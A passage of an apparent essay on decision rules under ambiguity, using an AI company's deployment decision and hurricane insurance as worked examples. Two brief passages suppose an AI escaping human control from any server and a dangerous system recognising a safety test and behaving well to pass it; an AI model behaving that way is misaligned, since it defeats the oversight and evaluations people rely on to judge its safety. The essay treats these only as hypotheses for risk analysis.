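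Σ wᵢ φ(EUᵢ(f)).

If φ is a straight line, the rule ranks acts exactly as expected utility theory does. If φ bends downward, each extra unit of expected utility adds less than the one before, so a drop in expected utility on one forecast lowers an act's value more than an equal gain on another raises it. The person then dislikes a spread of expected utilities, just as a risk-averse investor dislikes a spread of returns.

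One convenient choice is φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a larger a means greater aversion to ambiguity. With a at 1, the score of deployment in the running example is

−(0.9 × e^(−0.976) + 0.1 × e^3) = −2.348.

On the original scale, this score is equivalent to a guaranteed utility of −ln 2.348, or about −0.85, so the company would rather not deploy. When a is 0.1, the equivalent utility is +0.50, close to the expected utility of 0.58, and the company deploys. The decision changes when a is about 0.5. As a grows without limit, the equivalent utility approaches −3, the maxmin score.

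A board can find its value of a by considering a simpler choice. Suppose two advisers are equally credible, and a project has an expected utility of +1 if one is right and −1 if the other is. With a at 1, the board would give up 0.43 units of utility to get out of the project. At the break-even value of 0.5 it would give up 0.24, and at 0.1 only 0.05. A board that finds 0.43 excessive should not set a to 1 for the deployment decision.

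The decision also depends on the size of the stakes. If every utility in the running example were a tenth as large, a company with a = 1 would deploy, because dividing the utilities by ten has the same effect as dividing a by ten. Ellsberg's cautious person behaves similarly and would accept the best estimate when betting with pennies.

Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed, gets different answers, and has some idea of how credible each expert is. The manager may think there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but has much less basis for that figure than for a lottery's known 20% chance of paying out, and so treats the first kind of uncertainty more cautiously. Their model allows violations of P2 only where the person is unsure which probability is right, and requires ordinary expected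 utility where the odds are known.

Supporters of the smooth rule like that it separates beliefs, which the weights express, from the attitude to ambiguity, which φ expresses. Scientists could supply the weights and a board could choose φ. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply to the economist Larry Epstein's 2010 thought experiments against the rule, defends this separation and the possibility of measuring a person's attitude. Hill doubts that the rule deals with Ellsberg's original concern that the quality of evidence should affect choices. The quality of evidence is a matter of belief, but the smooth rule puts all beliefs into ordinary probabilities. The caution that poor evidence seems to justify then has to come from φ, which is a parameter for taste.

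The weights are also hard to find. Klibanoff and colleagues derived them from preferences between bets on which prior is right, and nobody can settle such a bet about human extinction. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) provide axioms that use only preferences between ordinary acts. They study a case in which the person believes that observation could reveal the true probability law. That belief is reasonable for a long series of similar events, but much less so for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

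### Planning for a model that may be wrong

Engineers use robust control to design machines that still work if the designer's model is somewhat inaccurate. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent applied the idea to economic policy. Their decision-maker has a favoured model but imagines an opponent who can replace it with a worse one. The further the opponent moves from the favoured model, the larger the penalty the opponent pays, so remote possibilities matter only if they are very damaging. Hill notes that this is a special case of the variational rule, which scores an act by

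min [EUₚ(f) + c(p)], over all probability distributions p,

where c(p) is the penalty for using p. Maxmin is the version in which the penalty is zero inside the set of priors and infinite outside it. Some other penalties violate P4 as well as P2, because the person may judge one event a better bet than another for small prizes but not for large ones. Hansen and Sargent's own penalty, applied to a single favoured model, violates neither, because it ranks acts as expected utility theory would with a more risk-averse utility scale.

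The smooth rule with φ(x) = −e^(−ax) has the same structure. Its score, returned to the original scale, equals

min [Σ qᵢ EUᵢ + (1/a) Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/wᵢ)],

where the opponent chooses new weights q and pays for moving them away from the company's weights w. With a at 1, the opponent raises the weight on the 20% forecast from 10% to 86%. Deployment then has an expected utility of −2.43, and the penalty of 1.57 brings the score to −0.85, as before. A company that finds it hard to choose φ might find it easier to ask how wrong its weights could be.

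The score depends on what the opponent is allowed to change. If the company applied the same penalty to the probability of catastrophe itself, starting from 2.108%, deployment would score −15.1. The score would be the same even if all the advisers agreed on 2.108%, so this kind of rule reflects distrust of the figure, not disagreement between forecasters. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) combines the two concerns, so that a decision-maker can be unsure which model is best and also suspect that all of them are wrong.

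### Regret and the size of a release

Savage himself proposed a rule for cases without agreed probabilities, in the same book as his postulates. It looks at regret, which is how much worse an act does than the best available act would have done. Using the two forecasts as the possibilities, the regret of act f on forecast p is

max EUₚ(g) − EUₚ(f),

where g ranges over all the available acts. Minimax regret chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest. If the 0.12% forecast is right, not deploying has a regret of 0.976. If the 20% forecast is right, deploying has a regret of 3. The company should therefore not deploy.

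This rule has no parameter for caution. The company only has to choose which forecasts and options to list, but the list of options can change the result in a way that P1 forbids. Suppose the company could also deploy a much more powerful version, worth 5 if the lower forecast is right and −10 if the higher one is. The largest regret is now 5 for not deploying, 4.024 for deploying the original system and 10 for deploying the powerful one. Under this rule, the company should now deploy the original system, although the only change is an added option that it does not take. Defenders can reply that decision-makers are also responsible for missed opportunities. Even so, anyone who writes the list of options could influence the decision by adding a reckless one.

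Suppose the company can release the system to a fraction x of its customers, and that both the benefits and the risk shrink in proportion. Its regret is then 0.976(1 − x) if the lower forecast is right and 3x if the higher one is. The largest regret is minimized when these are equal, at x = 0.976/3.976, or about 24.5%, where it is only 0.74. The smooth rule with a at 1 also recommends a partial release, to about 27% of customers, although it rejects a full one. Maxmin still rules out any release, because even a small one has negative expected utility under the 20% forecast.

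Partial release makes sense if the danger comes from separate uses of the system. If each customer has a small, independent chance of causing a catastrophe, a quarter of the customers create roughly a quarter of the risk. But one copy might be enough. An AI that can escape human control could do so from any server, whether the company has a thousand customers or a million. The probability and the loss then stay the same at every size of release, and only the benefit shrinks. The expected utility of releasing to a fraction x is

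x(1 − p) − 19p.

At 24.5%, this is 0.22 on the lower forecast and −3.60 on the higher one, both worse than the figures for a full release (0.976 and −3). A partial release no longer works as a compromise, because it carries the whole danger for a fraction of the benefit. The choice is again between releasing to everyone and releasing to no one, and minimax regret favours releasing to no one.

### Demanding more confidence when more is at stake

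Every rule that uses a set of priors requires someone to choose the set's size. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, says that theorists have paid surprisingly little attention to this choice, perhaps because they were more interested in finding axioms than in giving practical advice. A very large set leads to paralysis or extreme caution, and a very small one makes the decision depend on claims that nobody has much confidence in.

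Brian Hill and Richard Bradley developed a rule that uses several sets of probabilities, one inside another. The smallest contains the best-supported ones. Each larger set supports vaguer claims, in which the decision-maker can have more confidence. A forecaster might have low confidence that the chance of a flood is exactly 25%, but medium confidence that it is between 20% and 30%. More research can raise confidence without changing the best estimate, as when someone checks several weather models and still concludes that the chance of rain is 30%.

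The decision-maker then chooses a set to match the importance of the decision. In the maxmin version of this confidence approach, the score is

min EUₚ(f), over all p in D,

where D is the set that gives as much confidence as the stakes require. For a trivial decision a best guess may be enough, while a matter of life and death calls for a wider set. P4 has to go, because a person may use different probabilities for a bet of a dollar and a bet of a million. In return, Hill argues, the approach separates beliefs from attitudes. The nested sets describe the evidence, and the choice of D describes how much confidence the person wants before acting.

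Hurricane insurers need such a rule. The main database of hurricanes that have struck the Atlantic coast of the United States contains about 300 storms, of which only a third were major, so insurers rely on scientific models. In 2007 a Florida regulator collected 972 of them. One leading modelling firm, Risk Management Solutions, averages 13 models and gives more weight to those that would have predicted past storms best. But it scores the models against the same records that were too sparse for setting prices, and different scoring methods can rank the models differently.

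*Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty* describes an alternative that Roussos, Bradley and Frigg worked on with an insurance company. In its simplified example, an insurer sells one contract that pays £100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2025. Ten models put the probability between 0.61% and 0.92%, with a weighted average of 0.72%. The insurer has to cover the expected payout and the £5,000 cost of keeping £100,000 in reserve. Its scientists have low confidence that the probability is 0.70–0.71%, medium confidence that it is 0.68–0.76% and high confidence that it is 0.61–0.91%.

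The insurer rates the stakes at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. It requires high confidence only for stakes of 0.9 or above, so it uses the medium-confidence range and prices the contract at the worst figure in that range.

| Method | Probability used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.72% | £5,720 |
| Average, doubled for safety | 1.44% | £6,440 |
| Confidence approach | 0.76% | £5,760 |

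If the stakes had required high confidence, the price would have been £5,910. Doubling the average produces an even higher price, and the insurer has no reason to double it instead of, say, adding a fifth. However, this example is easy because the models differ by a factor of only 1.5, compared with more than 160 for the two AI forecasts.

An insurer can also use this approach to choose between markets. Bradley imagines an insurer whose best estimates of loss are the same for hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Pakistan, but whose evidence about hurricanes is much stronger. To reach the same level of confidence for earthquakes, the insurer has to consider a wider range of models and therefore charge more. If both markets offer the same price, the insurer should sell hurricane cover, unless it has already sold so much that it needs earthquake contracts to spread its risk.

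Roussos and colleagues suggest that scientists should construct the nested sets, senior managers should decide how to measure the stakes, and shareholders should decide how much confidence to demand. They say the method also works when the sources are disagreeing experts instead of models.

Suppose the AI company's scientists have low confidence that the risk is 2.108%, medium confidence that it is between 0.12% and 4%, and high confidence only that it is between 0.12% and 20%. Deployment scores 0.58, 0.2 and −3 on these sets. The company should deploy if medium confidence is enough, but not if it needs high confidence. A set rules out deployment only if it extends above 5%, so the scientists can concentrate on how confident they are that the risk is below 5%.

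An existential catastrophe presumably has the highest stakes on any scale, so the approach selects the widest set that the policy allows and gives the same answer as maxmin would with that set. Its flexibility is more useful for a company's many smaller decisions, such as whether to release a minor update, than for the decision where the disagreement matters most.

### When experts are vague and when they conflict

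A single set of priors does not show whether the experts disagree with one another or agree that they are unsure. Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud objected that the usual practice of combining experts' opinions before deciding removes this distinction before the decision-maker can respond to it. They proposed a rule that treats the decision-maker's attitude to imprecision in the experts' opinions separately from the attitude to conflict between them.

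A simplified version has two steps. The company first scores an act separately for each expert. It uses the worst probability in that expert's range if the company is fully averse to imprecision, or the midpoint if it is indifferent to imprecision. It then combines the experts' scores. If it is averse to conflict between experts, it uses the least favourable weighting of the experts from a range of weightings.

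Suppose two experts both say that the risk of deployment is between 1% and 7%. In another case, one says it is exactly 1% and the other says exactly 7%. In that second case, the company considers giving each expert a weight anywhere from 30% to 70%, or weights them equally if it does not mind conflict between their estimates.

| Company's attitude | Both say 1–7% | One says 1%, the other 7% |
|---|---|---|
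| Averse only to imprecision | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Averse only to conflict | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| Maxmin over the combined range | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The first company deploys only when the experts conflict, and the second only when they are vague. Maxmin over the combined range can't express either attitude. The distinction is useful for describing people, since Smithson's participants generally preferred experts who agreed on a vague estimate over experts who gave precise but conflicting ones. It is less clear that a company should care about the distinction. One argument that it should is that when experts conflict, at least one of them has made a mistake, whereas experts who share a vague opinion may be describing the evidence correctly.

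In the running example, each adviser gives a precise figure, so only the attitude to conflict between them matters. The company refuses to deploy if the highest weight it considers giving the concerned adviser is above about 24.5%, so whoever sets that upper limit decides the outcome.

### Can one extreme forecaster decide the matter?

Under maxmin, a single adviser can prevent deployment by giving any forecast above 5% that the company accepts as reasonable, no matter how many other advisers disagree or how good their arguments are. An adviser who gives a very low forecast cannot secure deployment in the same way, because the score depends only on the highest forecast.

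To see how the other rules respond, suppose a third adviser puts the risk at 99% and the company gives this forecast only 1% of the weight. The other two forecasts keep the same weights relative to each other. Under the new forecast, deployment has an expected utility of −18.8.

| Rule | Score with two forecasts | Score with the third added |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Maxmin | −3.00 | −18.80 |
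| Worst and best mixed, α = 10% | 0.58 | −1.00 |
| Smooth rule, a = 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| Smooth rule, a = 1 | −0.85 | −14.2 |

Only expected utility still favours deployment, and it would stop doing so if the third forecast had more than about 3% of the weight. Minimax regret already opposed a full release. If the company can release to only some customers, the share that minimises regret falls from 24.5% to 4.9%. The unanimity rule's result does not change, because the forecasts already conflicted, but a single forecast like the third would be enough to break an agreement among all the others.

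With a at 1, the smooth rule hardly protects the company from an extreme forecast, even though it takes account of credibility. Suppose every other adviser says 0.12%, so that deployment would otherwise be worth 0.976. A forecast of 99% would still block deployment with a weight of only about four in a billion, because the exponential function greatly magnifies large losses. Nobody can assign weights that accurately, so a company that uses this rule should check how φ treats very bad outcomes as well as moderate ones.

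Advisers may also exaggerate once they know the rule. Under a linear average, someone with 1% of the weight can raise the expected probability by at most one percentage point. Under maxmin or the mixed rule, the same person's influence is limited only by what the company considers reasonable. The company can reduce this influence by capping each expert's weight, as the simplified rule for conflicting experts does. If the 99% forecast were capped at 2% of the weight, and the others kept their 90/10 split, deployment would still score at least 0.19.

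Defenders of maxmin reply that the set of priors is the decision-maker's own and need not include every probability that somebody proposes. The company can leave out the 99% forecast if it finds the reasoning unconvincing. The insurer in the hurricane example similarly left out the most pessimistic model, at 0.92%, since even its high-confidence range stopped at 0.91%. But leaving out that model changed the price by at most £10, whereas leaving out a forecast of AI catastrophe can reverse the decision.

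The company therefore needs a reason for its exclusions. Bradley mentions existing proposals to include only sources above some threshold of reliability, or only models close enough to the best one. He warns that either can become an arbitrary filter unless someone can justify the cutoff. For AI, the reliability test is hard to apply because accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions was almost unrelated to concern about existential risk. The closeness test would require agreement on which forecast is best, which is what the advisers disagree about.

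The company could at least choose its criteria before it asks for forecasts, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to get a preferred answer. It might require that several qualified people independently support a figure after hearing the arguments against it. A lone forecast of 99% could easily fail this test. The 20% forecast, which is enough for maxmin to rule out deployment, would be much harder to exclude, because it was the median of 11 specialists who had debated the question with their opponents for eight weeks.

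## Is it irrational to care about ambiguity?

Rules that give weight to ambiguity can look reasonable when a person makes a single choice. Critics focus on cases where the person chooses several times or learns something between choices. In those cases, someone who follows the maxmin rule, which ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors, can end up paying and getting nothing in return, or paying to avoid free information. Some philosophers also argue that a perfectly rational person would never have a range of probabilities.

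### How a change of mind can cost money

Ellsberg's three-colour urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People typically prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Suppose someone draws a ball and, before showing it, announces that it is not yellow. The choice is now between betting on black and betting on red.

A follower of the maxmin rule who counts every division of the 60 balls as reasonable will use this news to update the probabilities under each division. If the urn holds B black balls, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + B), which can range from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of black can range from 0 to 2/3. If the prize is $100 and utility is proportional to money, the lowest expected values are as follows.

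| Bet | Before the draw | After learning that the ball is not yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $0 |

The person's preference has reversed. Betting on black was attractive because black and yellow together made up a known number of balls, and that advantage disappears once yellow is ruled out.

A dealer can exploit the reversal. Suppose the person holds a ticket for "red or yellow" and accepts the dealer's offer to exchange it for "black or yellow" for $1, with a free right to change back if the ball is not yellow. If the ball is yellow, both tickets pay $100. If it is not, the person changes back. Either way, they end up $1 worse off than if they had kept the original ticket. The dealer could charge $30 for each exchange, and the person would then lose $30 if the ball is yellow and $60 if it is not.

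The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein use problems like this in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) to argue that Ellsberg's choices are irrational. In an earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), they show that someone who doesn't foresee changing their mind can choose a plan that pays less than an available alternative in every possible state.

People who follow Savage's sure-thing principle avoid this trap because they ignore the yellow prize when choosing between red and black. Ellsberg's respondents take it into account, so their choices before the draw imply two conflicting views of what they should do after it.

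### What it costs to avoid the loss

Marciano Siniscalchi, another economist, thinks ambiguity-averse people can avoid such losses if they accept a trade-off. *Two out of three ain't bad*, his reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, describes two properties of Savage's theory. Consequentialism means that a choice depends only on what can still happen, not on past actions or prizes the person can no longer win. Dynamic consistency means that a person later wants to carry out the plan that seemed best at the start. Together, these properties are equivalent to the sure-thing principle combined with Savage's way of updating. A theorist who wants to allow every attitude to ambiguity must therefore give up at least one of the two properties in some cases.

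Under sophisticated planning, the person gives up dynamic consistency but foresees that they will change back to red, so they refuse the dealer's offer. The economist Robert Strotz described this approach in the 1950s as choosing "the best plan among those he will actually follow". It prevents the certain loss, but the person can't get the bet they most want. They would pay up to $33.33 for an exchange that they could not reverse, but nothing for the same exchange with a free right to reverse it. For a follower of Savage, adding a free right to reverse can never make an offer worse.

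A person can instead give up consequentialism, through what the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. They decide before the draw to bet on black and keep to that decision even after learning that the ball is not yellow. Ellsberg's answer to Pratt was similar, because he valued a bet on red partly because a coin toss could have given him black.

The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff showed how a person could stick to such a plan by discarding, when they update, the priors that would lead them to abandon it. In the urn example, the person can discard every division with fewer than 15 black balls. After the news, the chance of black is then between 1/3 and 2/3, so a bet on black has the same lowest expected value as a bet on red, and the person has no reason to switch.

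Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this makes people respond to sunk costs, which is money already spent that they can't recover. Suppose a person will bet on red or black if the ball is not yellow, and can pay beforehand to add a $100 prize for yellow. Under maxmin, the best plan is to buy the extra prize and bet on black if it costs $30, but to save the money and bet on red if it costs $40. A resolute person who learns that the ball is not yellow therefore bets on black if they paid and red if they didn't, although the available prizes and the information about the urn are the same in both cases.

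Siniscalchi replies that the payment matters only because it affects which plan is best at the start. The same difference would appear between people who were given the yellow prize for free and people who did not have it. He still dislikes resolute updating, because it can make the ambiguity of a person's information depend on a prize they can no longer win. Ellsberg had described ambiguity as a feature of the information itself. Suppose that of 90 balls, 30 are red, at most 30 are black and the rest are yellow. After learning that the ball is not yellow, a person should think that the chance of black is between 0 and 1/2. But if yellow would have paid the same prize as a winning bet, Hanany and Klibanoff's method can lead the person to discard every prior except the one that makes the chance exactly 1/2.

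Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider kept consequentialism and restricted the set of priors so that plans never unravel. Their condition, called rectangularity, applies to news that a person expects to receive. For any two priors P and Q in the set, it must also contain the prior R that takes the probability of each possible piece of news E from P and everything after the news from Q:

R(s) = P(E) × Q(s | E), for every state s in E.

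The three-colour urn fails this test when the news is whether the ball is yellow. If 60 balls are yellow, the chance that the ball is not yellow is 1/3. If none are yellow, the chance that a non-yellow ball is red is also 1/3. Multiplying the two gives red a probability of 1/9, or 10 balls out of 90, although the person knows that 30 are red. If the person added every prior the condition requires, the lowest expected value of "black or yellow" would fall to zero, and they would no longer make Ellsberg's choice.

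Rectangularity is more natural when a person's doubts at different stages are separate. For example, a company might have one range of probabilities for how fast AI will progress and another for the danger at each pace. It could then learn the pace without wanting to abandon its plan. But people can't choose what they will learn to suit their priors, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain that requiring rectangularity protects the theory by excluding ordinary kinds of news.

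### Why would anyone pay not to learn?

A sophisticated planner can have a reason to avoid information. In Ellsberg's urn, someone who must bet without being told whether the ball is yellow will choose "black or yellow", whose lowest expected value is $66.67. If they will be told before betting, they know they would bet on red when the ball is not yellow. That plan is equivalent to betting on "red or yellow", whose lowest expected value is only $33.33, so they would pay up to $33.33 not to be told.

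New information can also widen a range of probabilities, an effect philosophers and statisticians call dilation. In extreme cases, the range widens whatever the information turns out to be. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a bent coin out of sight. The bent coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 20% and 80%. The person then offers a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if the fair coin landed heads. The ticket's expected payout is $50, so buying it gives an expected profit of $10.

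Now suppose that the buyer will first hear whether the two coins match. If b is the bent coin's chance of heads, the chance that the fair coin landed heads, given a match, is

0.5b / [0.5b + 0.5(1 − b)] = b.

This could be anything from 20% to 80%. If the coins differ, the chance is 1 − b, which has the same range. Either way, the lowest expected value of the ticket is now $20, so a follower of the maxmin rule will not pay $40 for it. A follower who foresees this would pay up to $10 to avoid hearing the news, so that they can still buy the ticket.

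Refusing the news is odd because it does no harm under any prior in the person's set. If b is 80%, the best plan is to buy only after a match, which raises the expected profit from $10 to $20. If b is 20%, buying only after a mismatch also raises it to $20. If b is 50%, the news makes no difference. The person avoids the news because they don't know how to use it, and they would refuse the ticket after either result.

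A company could have the same problem with a safety test. Suppose two advisers both put the risk of catastrophe at 4%, so that deploying is worth 0.2 with the utilities of the running example. Both think the system has an even chance of passing the test, but they disagree about what the result would mean. One thinks a pass would lower the risk to 1% and a fail would raise it to 7%. The other thinks a dangerous system would recognise the test and behave well, so a pass would raise the risk to 7% and a fail would lower it to 1%.

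Each adviser thinks the test would be worth 0.2 to a company that followed their advice, because it could avoid deploying when the risk is 7%. But a company that uses maxmin over both opinions would not deploy after either result, since the higher of the two estimates would always be 7%. If it could not commit to a plan beforehand, it would prefer to skip the test and deploy. A rule meant to make the company cautious would therefore lead it to avoid a safety test. A company that followed Savage and gave both advisers equal weight would still put the risk at 4% after either result, so the test would not help, but the company would have no reason to avoid it.

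### Should this be embarrassing?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein apply Gilboa's test of whether people regret their choices after seeing them analysed. They think most people would be embarrassed to learn that their preferences make them respond to sunk costs or avoid information. A statistician who chose not to look at free data, for example, would need to justify that choice.

Siniscalchi replies that the person in these examples wants to keep a commitment and does not dislike information as such. Hearing whether the ball is yellow gives them more information, but it also means they will abandon their original plan. If they could bind themselves to a plan, news could never make them worse off, because they could plan to ignore it. Siniscalchi compares this with preferring an even chance of $10 to a certain $2. That preference does not prove that a person likes risk, because the risky option also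 has a higher average prize.

He describes another version of the urn problem where the news about whether the ball is yellow can be useful. Without it, the person can bet only on "red or yellow" or on black alone. With it, they can choose yellow if the ball is yellow and black if it is not, which amounts to a bet on "black or yellow". If they could commit to this plan, the news would raise their lowest expected value from $33.33 to $66.67. But without commitment, they would choose red when the ball is not yellow, and their lowest expected value would be $33.33, the same as without the news.

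Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that people sometimes have good reasons to limit their own choices. A player in a game may want to influence an opponent, and a smoker may throw away cigarettes because of a craving that reasoning can't remove. They think ambiguity is different because a decision-maker who dislikes the consequences of a model of uncertainty can adopt another. Siniscalchi answers that critics should examine only the preferences that a person keeps after reflection. If someone has thought about the change of mind and still holds both the earlier and the later preference, he argues, calling them irrational only expresses the critic's taste for dynamic consistency.

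Siniscalchi is right that these preferences are not contradictory and need not cause a certain loss. But committing in advance can be awkward. The company with the two advisers could take its test if it first bound itself to deploy regardless of the result. Its board would then have to defend ignoring a failed test, or explain why it ordered a test that could not change its decision. This gives the company a practical reason to reconsider its rule.

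Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people avoid ambiguous bets out of habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet often knows more about the odds, so caution is sensible, but on their account people wrongly apply the same caution to urns that nobody can manipulate. Siniscalchi doubts that this explains similar results from so many countries and age groups, and points out that some experiments tried to rule it out. Both sides could still recommend caution when another party has better information and an interest in misleading the decision-maker.

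### White's coin puzzle

The economists' dispute is mainly about choices. Philosophers have also asked whether a range of probabilities can be a rational state of belief. In 2010, Roger White used a puzzle involving dilation to argue against this.

Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true, and think its probability could be anything from 0% to 100%. A friend who knows the answer paints over both sides of a fair coin so that you can't tell which is heads. The friend then writes "true" on one side and "false" on the other, putting the correct word on the heads side. You toss the coin and it lands with "true" facing up. This means the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. You must therefore now give the claim and heads the same probability, but you started with 50% for heads and anything from 0% to 100% for the claim.

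You could keep heads at 50% and move the claim to 50% as well. That seems wrong, because tossing a fair coin gave you no evidence about the claim. You could instead let the probability of heads spread to the whole range from 0% to 100%. White thought that was wrong too, because you knew the coin was fair and knew before looking that either word would have the same effect. If you are certain your opinion will become imprecise once you look, it is hard to explain why it shouldn't be imprecise already. Someone who started with a 50% probability for the claim would avoid the puzzle.

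James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise probabilities, accepted that the probability of heads should spread into a range. Seeing "true" on the coin is evidence for heads if the claim is probably true, and for tails if it is probably false. You have evidence but don't know which side it favors, so it would be a mistake to treat heads as you would after an ordinary unseen toss.

Joyce's defence is a good answer to what we should believe, but it does not remove the practical problem, because someone who uses maxmin may still pay not to look at the coin. The defence implies that this person has a reason to look away even though their beliefs would respond correctly to what they saw. Whether that is acceptable depends on the decision rule as well as the beliefs.

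### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued that no decision rule can solve the problem. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) concludes that perfect rationality requires a precise probability even when the evidence seems too vague to support one, although it may allow different people to choose different probabilities. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems absurd to insist on a precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and more natural to say that the evidence supports a range such as 10% to 80%.

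His argument uses two bets on some claim H, which someone offers one immediately after the other.

| Bet | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| B | win $15 | lose $10 |

The person knows in advance that both offers are coming and that their opinion about H will not change between them. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so it is irrational to reject both. Someone with a precise probability for H would always accept at least one, because A is attractive if that probability is below 60% and B is attractive if it is above 40%.

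Suppose the person's probability for H ranges from 10% to 80%. Bet A's expected value is $12.50 at the bottom of the range and −$5 at the top. Bet B's is −$7.50 at the bottom and $10 at the top. A rule that lets the person refuse any bet with a negative expected value anywhere in the range will let them refuse both. Elga thinks this is plainly irrational, though he admits he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees.

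Elga also considers stricter rules, such as betting according to the midpoint of the range. The person would then treat H as if it had a probability of 45% and pay at most $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. But Elga asks why evidence too vague to support a probability of 45% should support a price of $45. If an imprecise opinion always leads to a precise price, there seems to be no reason to keep the opinion imprecise.

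Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. For example, people who use the maxmin rule can do so, although Elga lists it among the rules that allow someone to reject both bets. Each bet on its own has a negative lowest expected value, but a person who already holds bet A can turn a lowest expected value of −$5 into a certain gain of $5 by accepting B. Someone who looks ahead will see this and accept both. Elga's argument therefore works against people who apply maxmin to each bet in isolation, but not against those who consider the bets they already hold and the ones they expect.

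The argument is harder to answer for the unanimity rule, under which a person prefers an act only if it is better on every prior. Even after accepting A, the person cannot rank accepting B against rejecting it, because A alone is worth more than $5 if H is improbable. They could avoid the problem by comparing whole plans, since accepting both bets is better than rejecting both on every prior. But if they had rejected A, they would then have to accept B for that reason, while someone with the same beliefs who had never heard of A could still refuse B. The unanimity rule can therefore meet Elga's challenge only by giving up consequentialism.

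### Can evidence be too weak to justify one prior?

The objections so far are about consistency between choices or over time. In 2009 Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argued that rationality also requires people to have reasons for their beliefs. When there is too little information to support any particular prior, choosing one is arbitrary, and they thought it could be more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. They compared this to a moral dilemma, in which a person may have to compromise between two requirements they can't fully satisfy together.

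On this view, the problems with changing plans and refusing information are real drawbacks, but they do not settle whether it is irrational to care about ambiguity. Hill considers these dynamic problems the main point of dispute between followers of Savage and their critics, and notes that one has to weigh them against the advantage of responding to the quality of evidence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede part of the point in their *Rejoinder* (2009), which credits the founders of the ambiguity literature with exposing an important weakness in Savage's approach, which does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one.

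In climate science, for example, Heal and Millner show 20 published probability distributions for how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Many of the models share data and physical principles, so an analyst combining them would need to know how much they depend on one another and how well each one predicts. Economic models of climate damage are even harder to test because there has been little warming so far. Heal and Millner conclude that reducing all this to one distribution requires largely arbitrary judgments.

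Baron defends using a single probability even in such cases. He thinks ambiguity is a matter of perception, and that describing a situation differently can change whether its probabilities seem ambiguous. Someone who draws from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls normally feels they know the odds. They may feel less sure if told that the ball will come from the top layer and that nobody knows how many balls are in that layer. The odds are still the same, but some information now seems to be missing.

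Baron also proposes defining the "true" probability of a single event as the one that the best possible judge would give with all the available evidence. The best judge is the one whose past forecasts were closest to what happened. This definition gives forecasters something to aim at and works well for the weather, but for an event like human extinction, no record exists that could identify the best judge. Baron can reply that a decision-maker still has to use some best guess, and that ignoring it usually leads to worse choices. That is a strong argument for making an estimate, but it does not show that the evidence supports one estimate more than nearby ones.

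Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about cause prioritisation, drew a more radical conclusion in a series of essays in 2025. He argued against precise probabilities in almost all real situations, partly because people are unaware of many of the possible consequences of their actions. Using a range of probabilities instead often makes no difference to everyday decisions, since one option may be better across the whole reasonable range. But when people try to judge all of an act's effects on everyone, including people in the far future, he thinks the range is so wide that they have no compelling reason to prefer one act over another. If so, the acts are incomparable rather than equally good.

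In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Elga's title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Vasco Grilo rejects this conclusion because it depends on imprecise probabilities. His objection works only if Elga has shown that such probabilities are irrational. If Elga's bets show only that people should look at whole plans, they give DiGiovanni a reason to accept at least one of them, but not a way to rank acts whose long-term effects are unknown. But being able to avoid a certain loss is a low standard for a way of making decisions, and a view on which almost no act is better for the world than another needs stronger support.

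### What remains for a single irreversible choice

A company might have to decide only once whether to deploy an AI system, with no news beforehand that could change its mind and no way to reverse the decision. Money it has already spent will not affect which option the maxmin rule selects. Elga's bets do not arise either, because the company would need to be offered a bet that paid if deployment caused a catastrophe, and that bet would be worthless if the catastrophe killed everyone who could pay or collect. In this situation, nobody can use the company's ambiguity aversion to take money from it.

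A critic can still object that a rule that gives bad results in a series of choices must contain a mistake, even when the mistake does no harm. Elga's conclusion, for instance, is about what a perfectly rational person believes, so if true it also applies to single choices. The company can reply that it would plan ahead if it faced a series, and that planning ahead would change nothing when there is only one choice. The dispute then returns to whether the sure-thing principle is convincing in itself. The compromise that Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler describe is also most favourable to ambiguity aversion in the single-choice case, because the company loses little by being less consistent over time.

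Few real deployments are isolated in this way. The company may be unable to reverse a deployment, but it can usually run more tests beforehand. The objection about refusing information applies when it decides whether to run them, and it matters more when deployment is permanent, because the company can't use anything it learns later. Before adopting a rule, the company could list the possible results of each test and decide what it would do after each one. If it would deploy without a test but refuse to deploy after every possible result, its rule gives it a reason to avoid the test. It should then settle how to interpret the results, or reconsider the rule, before deciding whether to run the test.

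## Does aversion to ambiguity always favour caution?

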